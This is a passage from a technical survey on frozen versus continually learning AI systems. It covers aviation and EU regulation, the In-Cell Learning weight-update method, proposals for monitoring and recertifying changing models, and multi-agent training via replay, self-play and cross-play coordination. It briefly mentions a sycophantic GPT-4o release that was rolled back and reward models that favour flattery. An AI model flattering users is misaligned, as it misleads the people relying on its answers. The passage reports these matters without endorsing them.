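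The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more restrictive. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers models trained offline and "frozen" at the time of approval, and explicitly excludes online learning. EASA said that it would at first not accept even frozen models in the two most critical classes of airborne equipment, because it had too little experience with its own methods. The paper is preliminary guidance for applicants, and EASA states that it is not definitive.

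EASA (2026) is revising that guidance and has put a proposed Issue 03 out for comment until 12 August 2026. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. Covering reinforcement learning does not by itself mean allowing online learning, since a developer can train a policy by reinforcement learning and then freeze it, as with GT Sophy.

The European Union's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Under Article 15(4), the provider must design such a system to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loop. After a substantial modification, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a learning system and its performance do not count as substantial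 if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Like the FDA, the Act asks the provider to specify the permitted changes beforehand.

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications to bring the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation's own rules, according to a paper it prepared for a conference of aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026).

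None of these texts bans learning after release, but they make it expensive to introduce a change that the developer cannot describe in advance. For many developers, that is reason enough to freeze the system. Chatbots generally need no regulator's approval before release in the United States or the EU, so the reasons for freezing them are more often operational.

### One set of weights for many users

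A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the weights from memory. This reading often takes longer than the calculation. A server therefore handles requests in batches, reading the weights once to produce the next token for many users.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model whose 24 billion compressed weights take up 12.2 GB. If 32 users share the weights, the server reads 12.2 GB to give each user one more token. If each user had a personal version, the server would have to read about 390 GB to do the same. A million personal versions would fill 12.2 petabytes of storage.

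A developer can store less by keeping only each user's differences from a shared model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a file of differences takes up 0.1 to 0.4 GB for a model of about this size, so a million users would need 100 to 400 terabytes. Apple already serves one frozen base model with several small, swappable sets of extra weights. But combining the base model with a set of differences takes computation, and Liu and colleagues' prototype responded half as fast as the base model, which they attribute to an unoptimised implementation.

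Batching is a reason not to give each user their own weights, but it doesn't settle whether the developer should keep updating the shared weights, as Cursor does. What a shared model learns from one group of users changes its responses to everyone else. The developer also has to send new weights to every server, and a server can't simply continue a conversation from the intermediate results it stored while using the old weights.

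Fixed versions make faults easier to investigate. An engineer who has the weights, the full input and the random choices that the program made can usually reproduce a bad answer, or come close. A developer whose system updates every few hours could easily store every version. At one update every five hours, a 12.2 GB model would produce 1,752 versions a year, or about 21 terabytes. Finding out which update introduced the fault, and why, would be harder. If the weights changed after every request, a service as busy as Cursor Tab could not even save all the versions.

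Rolling back also requires a version the developer trusts. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o because it had the previous version ready. A developer whose system has been learning for months must first work out when the problem began. Returning to an earlier version discards everything useful the system has learned since.

Responsibility is also easier to assign when a system is fixed, because an investigator can establish who trained that version, who tested it and who approved its release. If a learning system causes harm, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes, the cause may lie in the original training, in what the system learned later, or in both. Thousands of users may have contributed to the later learning without knowing it. The developer may still be responsible for choosing to let the system learn from them, but it is harder to identify which decision was at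 fault.

### Updating a model without changing its file

Liu and colleagues claim that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing its certification, which matters more than the computing time. They use "certification" to cover a regulator's approval as well as the benchmark results, safety reviews, and tests of dependent software that a released model accumulates. All of these apply to one particular file. An ordinary update produces a different file, so people have to redo the work. The claim is plausible for a car or a medical device, but it is a premise of the paper. The experiments, which test what models learn and forget, do not measure how much work recertification takes.

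Their method uses the rounding that occurs when a developer compresses a model. A four-bit model file stores each weight as one of sixteen codes, and each block of weights shares a scale. Suppose the scale and the codes allow the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Any original weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, and the file does not record where in that interval it was. Liu and colleagues call the interval a *cell* and let an update move the weight only within it. If training moves this weight to 0.33, it still rounds to 0.3, so the code in the file stays the same.

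In the version of the method that they call CellFill, the formula for the weights in use guarantees this:

W = Ŵ + M · tanh(s · B · Aᵀ)

Ŵ holds the weights as the file gives them, and M holds the distance from each weight to the nearer boundary of its cell, less a small safety margin. Training adjusts only the small matrices A and B, while s is a constant. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no weight can move further than the distance in M, whatever training does to A and B. The developer leaves the original file unchanged and ships A and B separately, so deleting them restores the original model exactly.

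Liu and colleagues prove that rounding the updated weights returns the original codes, as long as the scales stay fixed and the computer stores the weights precisely enough. They also tested this in two runs, teaching an eight-billion-parameter model six sets of facts in turn. After each set, all 6.9 billion weights that the method constrains rounded to the expected codes. In two long runs with a smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion left the range of values that round to its original code.

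What the proof leaves open is how the updated model behaves. It is a different function from the original, and its behaviour changed considerably. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage, the eight-billion-parameter model fell from 67.7% to 59.5% after the first set of facts and to 54.0% after the sixth. A comparison run without the limit on movement had much the same trouble:

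| After six sets of facts | Weights kept in their cells | Weights free to move |
|---|---|---|
| Weights outside their cells | 0 | 2.01 billion (29%) |
| Average recall of each set when newly learned | 58% | 61% |
| Fall on HellaSwag, in percentage points | 13.7 | 14.5 |

With only one run of each kind, the small differences mean little. But the limit that kept the file intact clearly did not preserve the model's behaviour. An update full of falsehoods would pass the rounding check as easily as a good one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor would have to repeat the behavioural tests on the updated model, and they do not claim that their method satisfies any regulator.

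This weakens the connection between the method and the problem that motivates it. If behavioural tests are the expensive part of certification, an operator still has to pay for them after each update. The method does allow exact rollback, provide a stable reference for comparisons, and avoid repeating any approvals that concern the file itself.

The method also cannot keep updating one file indefinitely. Each set of facts uses up some of the room in the cells, so Liu and colleagues rounded the weights again after every second set and issued a new file. In the main eight-billion-parameter run, each rounding changed about a third of the codes. Recall of newly taught facts also fell, from 76% for the first set to 38% for the last. Of the project's 206 families of experiments, 190 consist of a single run. An operator selected all the facts used in the updates, so the method is closer to small,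 reversible retraining than to learning from live use.

### A fixed system also drifts from its test results

Freezing a model keeps M the same in the formula for the failure rate, but the inputs D can still change. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 4% of unusual ones, and 5% of requests in testing are unusual. Its overall failure rate is about 0.3%. If unusual requests later make up 20% of its use, the rate rises to nearly 0.9% with the same weights. Behdin and colleagues use this kind of change to argue that fixed policies are not the safer choice.

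Even so, a frozen system is easier to evaluate than one that learns. The rates of 0.1% and 4% still hold for the frozen model, so the developer can count how often each kind of request now occurs and recalculate the total. If the weights had changed, those rates would also be out of date. This advantage disappears when nobody has tested the new kinds of request, or when the outcome depends on how other people respond to the model and their responses have changed.

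Aviation guidance deals with part of this problem by limiting where an approval applies. EASA asks applicants to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions for which they developed the learned component. They use this definition to choose training data and later to monitor the data the system receives in service. A visual landing aid, for example, might be approved only for certain kinds of runway and weather. If flights start to fall outside those limits, the operator can tell that the test results no longer cover them, but only if someone chose to measure the conditions that changed.

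### Proposals for certifying a system that changes

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that regulators could limit how far a deployed model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and require a new evaluation when it reaches that limit. This requires a measure of drift. The distance between weights is easy to calculate, but it can be small even when performance drops. In-Cell Learning kept every weight within a narrow interval, and the model still lost 13.7 points on the HellaSwag benchmark.

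Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the change in behaviour from the change in weights. For small updates, theory gives:

average KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

The KL divergence measures how much the model's predicted probabilities have changed. δ is the change in the weights, and F is a matrix that records how sensitive the predictions are to each weight and to each pair of weights together. With billions of weights, F is too large to compute in full, so the researchers kept only the entries for single weights. In tests with random changes, this shortcut underestimated the drift by a factor of 16 when the weights used an eighth of the change they were allowed, and by a factor of 383 when they used all of it. A regulator would therefore need to measure drift by running the model. Even then, an average over many prompts could hide a large change on the few dangerous ones.

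Another proposal is to require logs of what a system learned and when. An investigator could use them to find the update after which a fault first appeared, though finding the cause within a large update would be harder. The logs would also contain a great deal of users' work, so keeping them would create a privacy problem.

The Oxford initiative also considers dividing a model into a stable part, which holds its safety behaviour, and a part that learns. In-Cell Learning gives some reason for caution, because its combined model behaved differently between versions even though the base file never changed. A related idea is to check after each update that the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour such as refusal are still there. If researchers had identified 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check those 50 far more often than they could repeat a full set of tests. The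 initiative acknowledges that the methods for this do not exist yet, since current ones study a model that does not change.

*Continuous certification* would replace a single approval with permanent monitoring, so that regulators could see a model's behaviour in real time. Evaluators would state how long they expected their results to stay valid. Auditors would need continuing access to the weights, the training data and the update process, a much closer relationship than most developers and regulators have now. Regulators would also need enough staff to act on what they saw.

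Behdin and colleagues recommend a version of this that a company can carry out itself, by monitoring performance, changes in the data and safety limits while the system learns, and by repeating live comparisons like Lyft's. A live comparison measures the effect on real users, so it can reveal problems that a laboratory test misses, but only after some users have experienced them. That may be acceptable when the risk is a slow taxi, but it is not acceptable for a landing aid. The fallback policy they recommend keeping ready would also need regular testing, because the world keeps changing after the policy's training ends.

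They also advise developers to disturb the system before release, for example by altering the rewards or distorting what it observes, to find out how well it adapts. Unlike an ordinary pre-release test, this tests the learning process as well as the policy it has reached so far. The result depends on which disturbances the developers choose.

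## How training environments leave other decision makers out

Changing rewards or distorting observations can show how a system copes when its surroundings change, but neither adds another decision maker. Most training environments treat other people's choices as part of the surroundings, like friction in a joint. A short mathematical argument shows when this is harmless.

### From a game to a single-agent problem

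A *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game, extends the Markov decision process to several players. In each state s, every player i chooses an action a_i using a policy π_i, which gives the probability of each action in that state. The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_n). Each player has its own reward function R_i, which, like the next state, depends on everyone's actions.

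Suppose a developer is training player 1 and there is one co-player, player 2, whose policy is fixed. The developer can then average over what player 2 might do:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over player 2's possible actions a₂

Averaging the rewards in the same way leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with one decision maker. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that the optimal policy for this process is a best response to the co-players' policies.

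The result still holds if the co-player has memory, provided the state includes that memory. For example, a driver may give way only if someone has just let her in. If the car cannot observe whether someone did, the problem becomes *partially observable*, and the car has to infer the missing part of the state from what it sees. If the co-player's policy changes, P₁ changes too, and the developer no longer has a fixed problem to solve.

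In the merging game, let q now be the probability that the other driver yields. Going then earns q − 10(1 − q) on average, which beats yielding only if q is above 10/11. As before, a car trained where q is 0.95 learns to go, which earns it 0.45 per merge. Where q is 0.85, the same frozen policy earns −0.65.

P is the same in both places in the full game, because two cars that both go always collide. But in the reduced problem, the probability that going ends in a collision rises from 5% to 15%.

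### What the average leaves out

The averaged problem contains a 5% risk of a crash without showing what causes it. Icy roads could produce the same figure, but unlike ice, the way people drive may change in response to a new kind of car.

The training environment also leaves out the other driver's rewards. In the full game, a driver who expects the car to go does better by yielding. Someone who has only P₁ and the car's own rewards cannot work this out, and so cannot predict how a sensible driver would respond to a new policy.

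Averaging can also hide differences between drivers. A q of 0.95 could mean that every driver yields 95% of the time, or that nineteen drivers in twenty always yield and the twentieth never does. In the second case, a car that could recognise the twentieth driver would yield to that one and earn an average of 0.95 per merge instead of 0.45. The car can do this only if the state includes something that distinguishes the drivers.

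Averaging over a partner's actions can lead even two learners with the same goal to a poor outcome. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two players choose among three actions and receive the same reward. They get 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. They get −20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 0 for any other mismatch. Against a partner who is still trying actions at random, the three actions yield average rewards of −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33. Each player therefore learns to prefer the third action, and the pair gets 4 instead of the possible 10.

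The average preserves immediate reactions. A driver who brakes whenever the car edges forward has a fixed policy, because her action depends on the state, which includes the car's position. But the average leaves out the chance that she will change her policy after a month of meeting such cars.

### Empty roads and recorded traffic

Every training environment has to put something in the place of π₂. The easiest option is to leave other decision makers out. This is accurate for tasks in which nobody else affects the result, such as proving a theorem, and it makes experiments easy to repeat. But a car that trained for the merge on an empty road would learn to go without waiting for other cars. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) criticises developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation when those systems will increasingly interact with one another.

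Developers of driving systems often replay recorded traffic. In the simulator that *DriveMLP* (2026) describes, the car in training moves freely while all other road users follow their recorded paths, whatever the car does. *DriveE2E* (2025) lists realism, reproducibility and efficiency among the advantages of replay. DriveMLP's developers also chose it because they reward the car for staying close to an expert's recorded path through the same scene. If the other cars could react, that path might no longer be sensible to follow.

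The people in a recording were reacting to the car that was there at the time. If the tested car slows down earlier than the original did, the recorded car behind it keeps coming and hits it. At a merge, a recorded driver who pulled into a gap will do so again even if the tested car is already there. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) reports many collisions with replayed traffic when the tested car departed from the recording, and far fewer when learned models controlled the other cars.

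It is less clear how much replay harms training. In *SimScale* (2025), simulated scenes with reactive traffic raised one network's benchmark score from 43.7 to 44.4 and another's from 45.6 to 46.7, although there were fewer of these scenes than ones with replayed traffic. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares training with reactive and replayed traffic in six-second test drives. Reactive traffic prevented more collisions early in the drive, while replay did better in the last two seconds. An even mixture gave the most robust results.

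### Scripted and learned drivers

A script is a rule that a programmer writes for the co-player. One common script, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a simulated car's acceleration from its own speed and from the distance and speed of the car ahead. Scripts take little compute to run and can react to the car being trained. They also behave the same way in every experiment, so researchers can compare results.

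Scripted co-players can respond only in ways that the programmer wrote. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, saw this when they tested their driving policy among the built-in cars of CARLA, a driving simulator. Sometimes their car pulled out to pass another and met an oncoming one. Both braked in time, but then neither did anything to end the standoff. A human driver would probably have backed up or waved the other car through.

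The pedestrians in the car's training simulator followed fixed paths. In 64 test scenes with someone walking over a crosswalk, the car passed behind the pedestrian in 71% of cases and stopped in 14%. Passing behind people is safe if they keep walking, which the simulated pedestrians always did.

Researchers who train AI systems to defend computer networks also use scripted attackers. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe MiniCAGE, a simulated company network with two attackers. One heads straight for the critical server, and the other tries to take over the whole network on the way. A defender that beats both has faced only two plans of attack. Real attackers change their methods to avoid detection, which McFadden and colleagues point out violates the assumption that transition probabilities are fixed.

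Developers can build a learned model of other drivers by training it to predict what recorded drivers do next, then let it control the other cars. The goal is traffic that is as realistic as the recordings but can also react. However, the recordings may contain few examples of people responding to the odd things a half-trained policy does. In ReactSim-Bench, the model that matched recorded traffic more closely did not always react better. A model called MTR scored worse than another, CTG, on realism but had fewer collisions with the tested car.

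Learned co-players can also fail to react. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) describes how its developers tried to replace replayed cars with cars controlled by a prediction model that took each car's goal as an input. The simulated cars mostly followed their recorded paths anyway. Since predicting every car's movements took more computation and brought no consistent gain, the developers went back to replay. They acknowledge that both kinds of traffic were unresponsive, so their result does not show that replay is as good as traffic that reacts.

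### Copies of the learner

In self-play, the traffic around a policy reacts to it and improves along with it, so training becomes harder without anyone designing harder scenes. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an automatic curriculum. Self-play also needs no recordings of human drivers. Sisask and colleagues trained one policy on the equivalent of 57 years of driving in eight to ten days, using a single graphics processor.

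While the copies learn, P₁ keeps changing. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, so the first learns to play something else, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. Freezing all the copies ends the cycle, and the final policy may then suit a world in which everyone else is a copy.

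Copies of a system can settle on conventions that people do not share. Sisask and colleagues, who hope to deploy their driving system in the Estonian city of Tartu, set up 63 test scenes there in which two copies of it would collide if neither slowed down. In each scene, one copy was on a main road and the other was behind a give-way line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the researchers hid the lines from the system, the outcome changed in only one scene.

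The developers had not rewarded the cars for respecting these lines, so the policy could have learned the rule only from the other cars, which were copies with no reason to follow it either. The merging game has two equilibria in which one car goes and the other yields. Two copies can avoid a crash by settling on either one, but a car in Tartu has to use the one that other drivers expect. Researchers can look for such mismatches through *cross-play*, which means testing separately trained policies together.

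Sisask and colleagues tried to make the copies less alike by varying their rewards. Some cars had a heavy penalty for collisions and others had almost none. The policy learned different styles of driving. Cars with a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs of cars would include one. But all the cars used the same network, and they differed only in ways the developers had thought of.

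Another option is to keep self-play close to human behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for driving as a model of human drivers would. TerraZero points out that this requires maintaining a second model, and that a related method, which penalises departures from recorded driving, ties the policy to the behaviour in those recordings.

Despite these problems, training with copies can beat the alternatives. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares ways of training a policy to imitate a teacher. On a simulated driving benchmark, the version in which every car in the scene supplied training data scored 3.1 points higher than the version with one learning car, and 14.6 points higher than plain imitation of recorded actions.

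### Who is present when a language model trains

Pretraining resembles replay because the model predicts the next token of a text, and the rest of the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. Even if the text records arguments between people, those people cannot respond to the model.

Developers then often use a *reward model*, a separate model that learns from people's judgements and scores new answers in their place. This costs far less than asking people about every answer. Developers usually freeze the reward model during this stage so that the language model has a steady target. A frozen reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, even where a person might tire of flattery after a week.

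Some language models now train alongside other models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Kimi K2.5, in which one model, the orchestrator, divides a task among as many as 100 subagents. Its developer, Moonshot AI, first trained the orchestrator with frozen subagents, which gave the orchestrator a stable problem to learn. It later trained the orchestrator and subagents together.

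*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) surveys similar systems in which developers train a coordinator around frozen specialist models. If the developer ships the coordinator with those same specialists, the averaging is accurate for them in deployment, but users and any outside systems may still behave in new ways.

### Three assumptions about the world

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue that mainstream AI research rests on three rarely stated assumptions. *Exogeneity* means the environment produces its data independently of the policy. *Stationarity* means deployment has the same statistics as training and testing. *Singleton framing* means the AI system is the only decision maker in the problem, and people are at most patterns for it to predict.

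In the merging game, singleton framing means averaging over the other drivers. This does not reduce the car's own reward as long as their policies stay fixed and the car can observe whatever tells them apart. Any change in q violates stationarity, and a change caused by the car also violates exogeneity.

These assumptions are safer when the deployment is small. A developer with ten automated cars in a city of a million drivers can reasonably assume exogeneity, because so few cars will hardly change anyone's habits, but a developer with 300,000 cars there cannot. Trivedi and colleagues accept that current methods should keep working in narrow domains, and direct their criticism at advanced systems that many people and organisations will respond to. The criticism is strong for those systems, but calling the whole approach a "category error" seems too sweeping, because the averaging is exact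 under conditions that some deployments meet.

### Changes that the deployment causes

Some changes would have happened without the AI system. Trivedi and colleagues call these exogenous and give seasonal variation as an example. *Endogenous* changes are those that other people or systems make in response to the deployed policy. To measure the damage, Trivedi and colleagues define a gap:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

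Here J_train is the policy's expected reward under the historical probabilities, and J_deploy is its expected reward under the probabilities that its deployment causes. If q falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the gap is 0.45 − (−0.65), or 1.10 per merge.

In practice, a developer who measured this gap would pick up both kinds of change. Suppose newcomers to the city would have lowered q to 0.92 even without automated cars, so that going would have earned 0.12. Suppose also that some patient drivers start avoiding the merge because the cars push in, which lowers q further to 0.85. Outside events then account for 0.33 of the loss, and the deployment for 0.77.

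To separate the two, the developer needs to know what q would have been without the cars. A similar city without them could provide an estimate. Lyft's method of switching a system on and off would work less well here, because drivers may keep their new habits after the system is switched off.

The distinction affects what retraining can achieve. If newcomers alone had lowered q to 0.85, the developer could retrain the car to yield, and yielding would remain the right policy until something else changed. But if the car's pushiness lowered q, a car that yields may change q again, which would make the new training data out of date soon after release.

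People's responses to a deployed policy can also help it. Drivers who learn that the car always goes have a reason to yield, which would raise q. Trivedi and colleagues focus on harmful responses, and argue that the more aggressively a policy exploits other people's habits, the faster those habits change.

### Whether broad training data solves the problem

A developer might reply that broad training data already contain many kinds of behaviour. A language model's training text includes the words of both polite and ruthless people, and a driving policy can train on traffic from many cities.

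This works for some changes. Suppose q is 0.95 in half of the training cities and 0.85 in the other half. A policy that cannot tell them apart faces an average q of 0.90. Going would earn −0.10 on average, so the policy learns to yield everywhere and earns 0. A policy that can tell them apart, perhaps from the last few hundred merges, goes in the courteous cities, yields in the others and earns 0.225 on average. Training on both kinds of city therefore keeps both policies from losing 0.65 per merge in the less courteous cities, but only the second policy benefits from the courteous ones.

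*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that an AI negotiator can become catastrophically overconfident if it is trained against people or systems whose tactics are too similar to one another.

Trivedi and colleagues consider a stronger version of the reply, that a sufficiently capable system learns to predict how everyone will respond to it. They object that data collected before a system's release cannot include people's responses to it, and that people may change their behaviour once they know that a system is predicting them. If those people are also modelling the system, it has to model their models of it, and so on without end, so its developer has to stop the regress somewhere. As evidence, they cite financial markets, where decades of better modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts.

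The comparison with markets is only partly convincing, because a car has to act well given how people drive now, not forecast how they will drive in two years. If drivers have no memory, every possible habit in the merging game is a value of q between 0 and 1, and a developer could train the car on all of them. But those data would not show how q depends on the car's own policy, which the developer needs to know when deciding what to release.

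Earlier releases and small trials can provide some evidence about how people will act once an AI system is deployed. But a trial with ten automated cars cannot show how people will drive once a third of the traffic is automated, and Trivedi and colleagues are mainly concerned with deployment on that scale.

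## Fixed policies with unfamiliar partners and rivals

A trial with ten automated cars could still show whether they cope with drivers whose habits are fixed but differ from those of the drivers in training. The same problem arises in games, and the simplest example has only two actions.

### Two good pairs that fail when swapped

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) describes a game in which two players each choose a or b without seeing the other's choice. Both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't.

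| | Second player chooses a | Second player chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses a | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses b | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a developer trains two pairs of policies separately by self-play. If a player's partner chooses a with probability p, choosing a earns p on average and choosing b earns 1 − p, so training favours a whenever p is above one half. The random starting weights put p slightly above or below one half, and each player's adjustment then increases its partner's payoff from adjusting in the same direction. One pair might end up always choosing a and the other always choosing b. Each pair would then earn 1 every round, the most the game allows, but if the developer swapped the partners, both new pairs would earn 0.

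Each pair has formed a *convention*. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) test whether two policies share a convention by comparing their rewards. Let J(π, π′) be the average reward when policies π and π′ play together, so that J(π, π) and J(π′, π′) are the scores each gets with a copy of itself. The policies follow the same convention if J(π, π′) is at most a small ε below the lower of those two scores, and different conventions if it is at least δ below, where δ is larger than ε. In the two-action game, policies with different conventions lose the whole reward when they play together.

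A policy's *self-play score* is its average reward with the partner it trained with. The *cross-play score* of a training method is the average reward when partners come from separate training runs. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write it as:

J_XP = E[ ½ J(π¹_A, π²_B) + ½ J(π¹_B, π²_A) ]

Here A and B are two independent runs of the same method, and the superscripts mark the first and second player. In the two-action game, the self-play score is 1, but the cross-play score is 0.5 because two runs settle on the same action half the time. With ten equally good actions, the cross-play score would be 0.1. A developer who looks only at self-play would see a perfect score in both cases.

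### Why a zero-sum equilibrium is safe

Backgammon and Go do not have this problem, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose policies x and y form a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, and the first player earns v on average when they play each other. Since y is a best response to x, no other policy earns the second player more against x. The payoffs add up to zero, so no other policy can leave the first player with less than v. The developer can therefore freeze x and know that it will average at least v against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each action with probability 1/3 averages 0 against everybody.

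The guarantee covers only v. A player who randomises in this way also averages 0 against someone who always plays rock, even though paper would win every time. The guarantee also requires training to have reached an equilibrium, which is hard to confirm in a game as large as Go. If it hasn't, an opponent trained against the policy may find the remaining weaknesses.

In the two-action game, the argument breaks down at the step from the second player's payoff to the first player's. The equilibrium partner's choice is the best one for both players, so any other choice can only make the first player worse off. MacQueen and Wright call the possible loss *vulnerability*:

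Vul_i(s, S′) = u_i(s) − min over s′ in S′ of u_i(s_i, s′)

Here u_i(s) is what player i earns with its training partners, s_i is its fixed policy, and S′ is the set of policies that strangers might use. A player who always chooses a has a vulnerability of 1 if strangers might use any policy, but 0 if the developer knows that all strangers choose a.

The merging game is a *mixed-motive* game, in which the players' interests partly conflict. A car that always goes earns 1 in equilibrium but can earn −10 against a stranger, so the policy of always going has a vulnerability of 11. Always yielding has a vulnerability of 0. A cautious developer could choose to have the car always yield, but it would then wait every time another car arrived at the same moment.

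With three players, the guarantee can fail even when the payoffs always add up to a constant. In MacQueen and Wright's example, player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or each other. In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes and the other two attack each other, so their gains and losses cancel. If only one of them attacks player 0 instead, that player wins a stake from player 0 but loses the same amount to the other attacker, so it gains nothing by switching. But if player 0's policy is frozen and the other two are replaced by strangers who both attack it, player 0 loses two stakes, even though relaxing was its part of an equilibrium.

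A policy can do well even without a guarantee. Self-play programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer Texas hold 'em. MacQueen and Wright's experiments with a much smaller poker game suggest a reason. In that game, self-play reaches strategies in a part of the game that closely resembles a set of separate two-player contests. But in Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, a self-play system called DORA did well against its own copies and poorly against human-like players.

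### Hanabi and its private signals

Researchers saw how much conventions could hurt performance in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players can give a limited number of hints, each telling a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The team tries to play the cards of each of five colours in order from one to five, for up to 25 points. Because hints are scarce, players often give them extra meanings, such as using a colour hint to tell a partner to discard a particular card.

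In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 policies with each of four methods and tested them in every combination. All four methods built on a leading self-play algorithm of the time.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
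| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost the same, so you can't tell from them which policies could play with strangers. In one pairing of separately trained policies, one hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card, but the partner took the hint to mean it should play the second.

*Other-play* trains a policy with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. The developer lists the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the ways of swapping the colours. Ordinary self-play maximises the expected return J(π¹, π²), while other-play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over the relabellings φ. If a policy uses blue hints as a private signal to discard, its partner may interpret red hints that way instead, so the signal becomes unreliable.

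A game with ten levers shows what kind of policy this favours. Two players earn a reward if they pull the same lever. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but a partner trained separately by self-play will match it only a ninth of the time, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-play shuffles the partner's choice among the nine during training, so the policy can reliably match its partner only on the tenth. It learns to pull that lever and earns 0.9 with any partner trained in the same way.

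Other-play helps less when no action stands out. In the two-action game, swapping a and b is a symmetry, so every policy averages 0.5 under other-play. Sometimes a convention also already exists that a newcomer should follow, as at the give-way lines in Tartu. Sriraman and colleagues argue that avoiding conventions is often impossible when AI systems work with people.

Card prediction is an extra training task in which the policy predicts which of its own cards it can play. Used alone, it raised the cross-play score more than other-play did. Hu and colleagues think it encourages policies to act on what the hints literally reveal about the cards.

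They also tested two policies with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. People averaged 15.75 points with the best policy trained with both additions and 9.15 with a self-play policy. The self-play policy had scored 20.99 in cross-play with policies that differed from it only in their random starting point. Cross-play with such similar policies was therefore a poor predictor of its score with people. Even the better policy scored well below its cross-play average when paired with people, so the test does not show that removing arbitrary signals is enough.

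Because tests with people are expensive, researchers often use stand-ins trained on records of human games. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides a standard set of stand-ins for Hanabi. According to the paper, they play better than agents trained only to imitate those records, while keeping a human style. Stand-ins make tests cheap and repeatable, but a policy that works with them may not work with people.

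### Training with varied partners

Much of the work since then has used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in pots, wait for soup and serve it. Research on it grew quickly after Carroll and colleagues introduced it as a test of human-AI cooperation in 2019. The kitchens are cramped, so even which way the cooks walk round a counter can become a convention.

*Fictitious co-play*, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, has two stages. The developer first trains several pairs by self-play from different random starting points, and saves copies from the beginning, middle and end of training. These copies provide partners with different habits and levels of skill. The developer then freezes them and trains a new policy to maximise its average reward with the whole pool:

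(1/K) Σ J(π, π_k), summed over the K partners in the pool

How much this helps depends on whether the new policy can tell its partners apart. Suppose half the pool always chooses a in the two-action game and half always chooses b. In a single round, no policy can average more than 0.5 points. Over ten rounds with the same partner, a frozen policy that copies its partner's previous choice averages 9.5 points out of 10.

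Training does not always find such a policy. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from one to four and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob earns 1 point for guessing the number and loses 1 for a wrong guess, or he can opt out for 0. There are 24 ways to match the signals to the numbers. A random guess loses Bob 0.5 points on average, so if he ignores earlier rounds he should opt out. But he sees the right number after every round and could work out Alice's code. In their experiment, a single policy trained with a small pool of Alices adapted fairly well to new ones, but as the pool grew it fell behind an alternative that infers the partner's type. They attribute this to training's tendency to settle on a general-purpose policy that does tolerably with everyone, because that is easier to learn than adapting.

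Hu and colleagues had also trained a population of policies in Hanabi but did not get high cross-play scores. This result fits the one-round calculation above, though their method differed from fictitious co-play.

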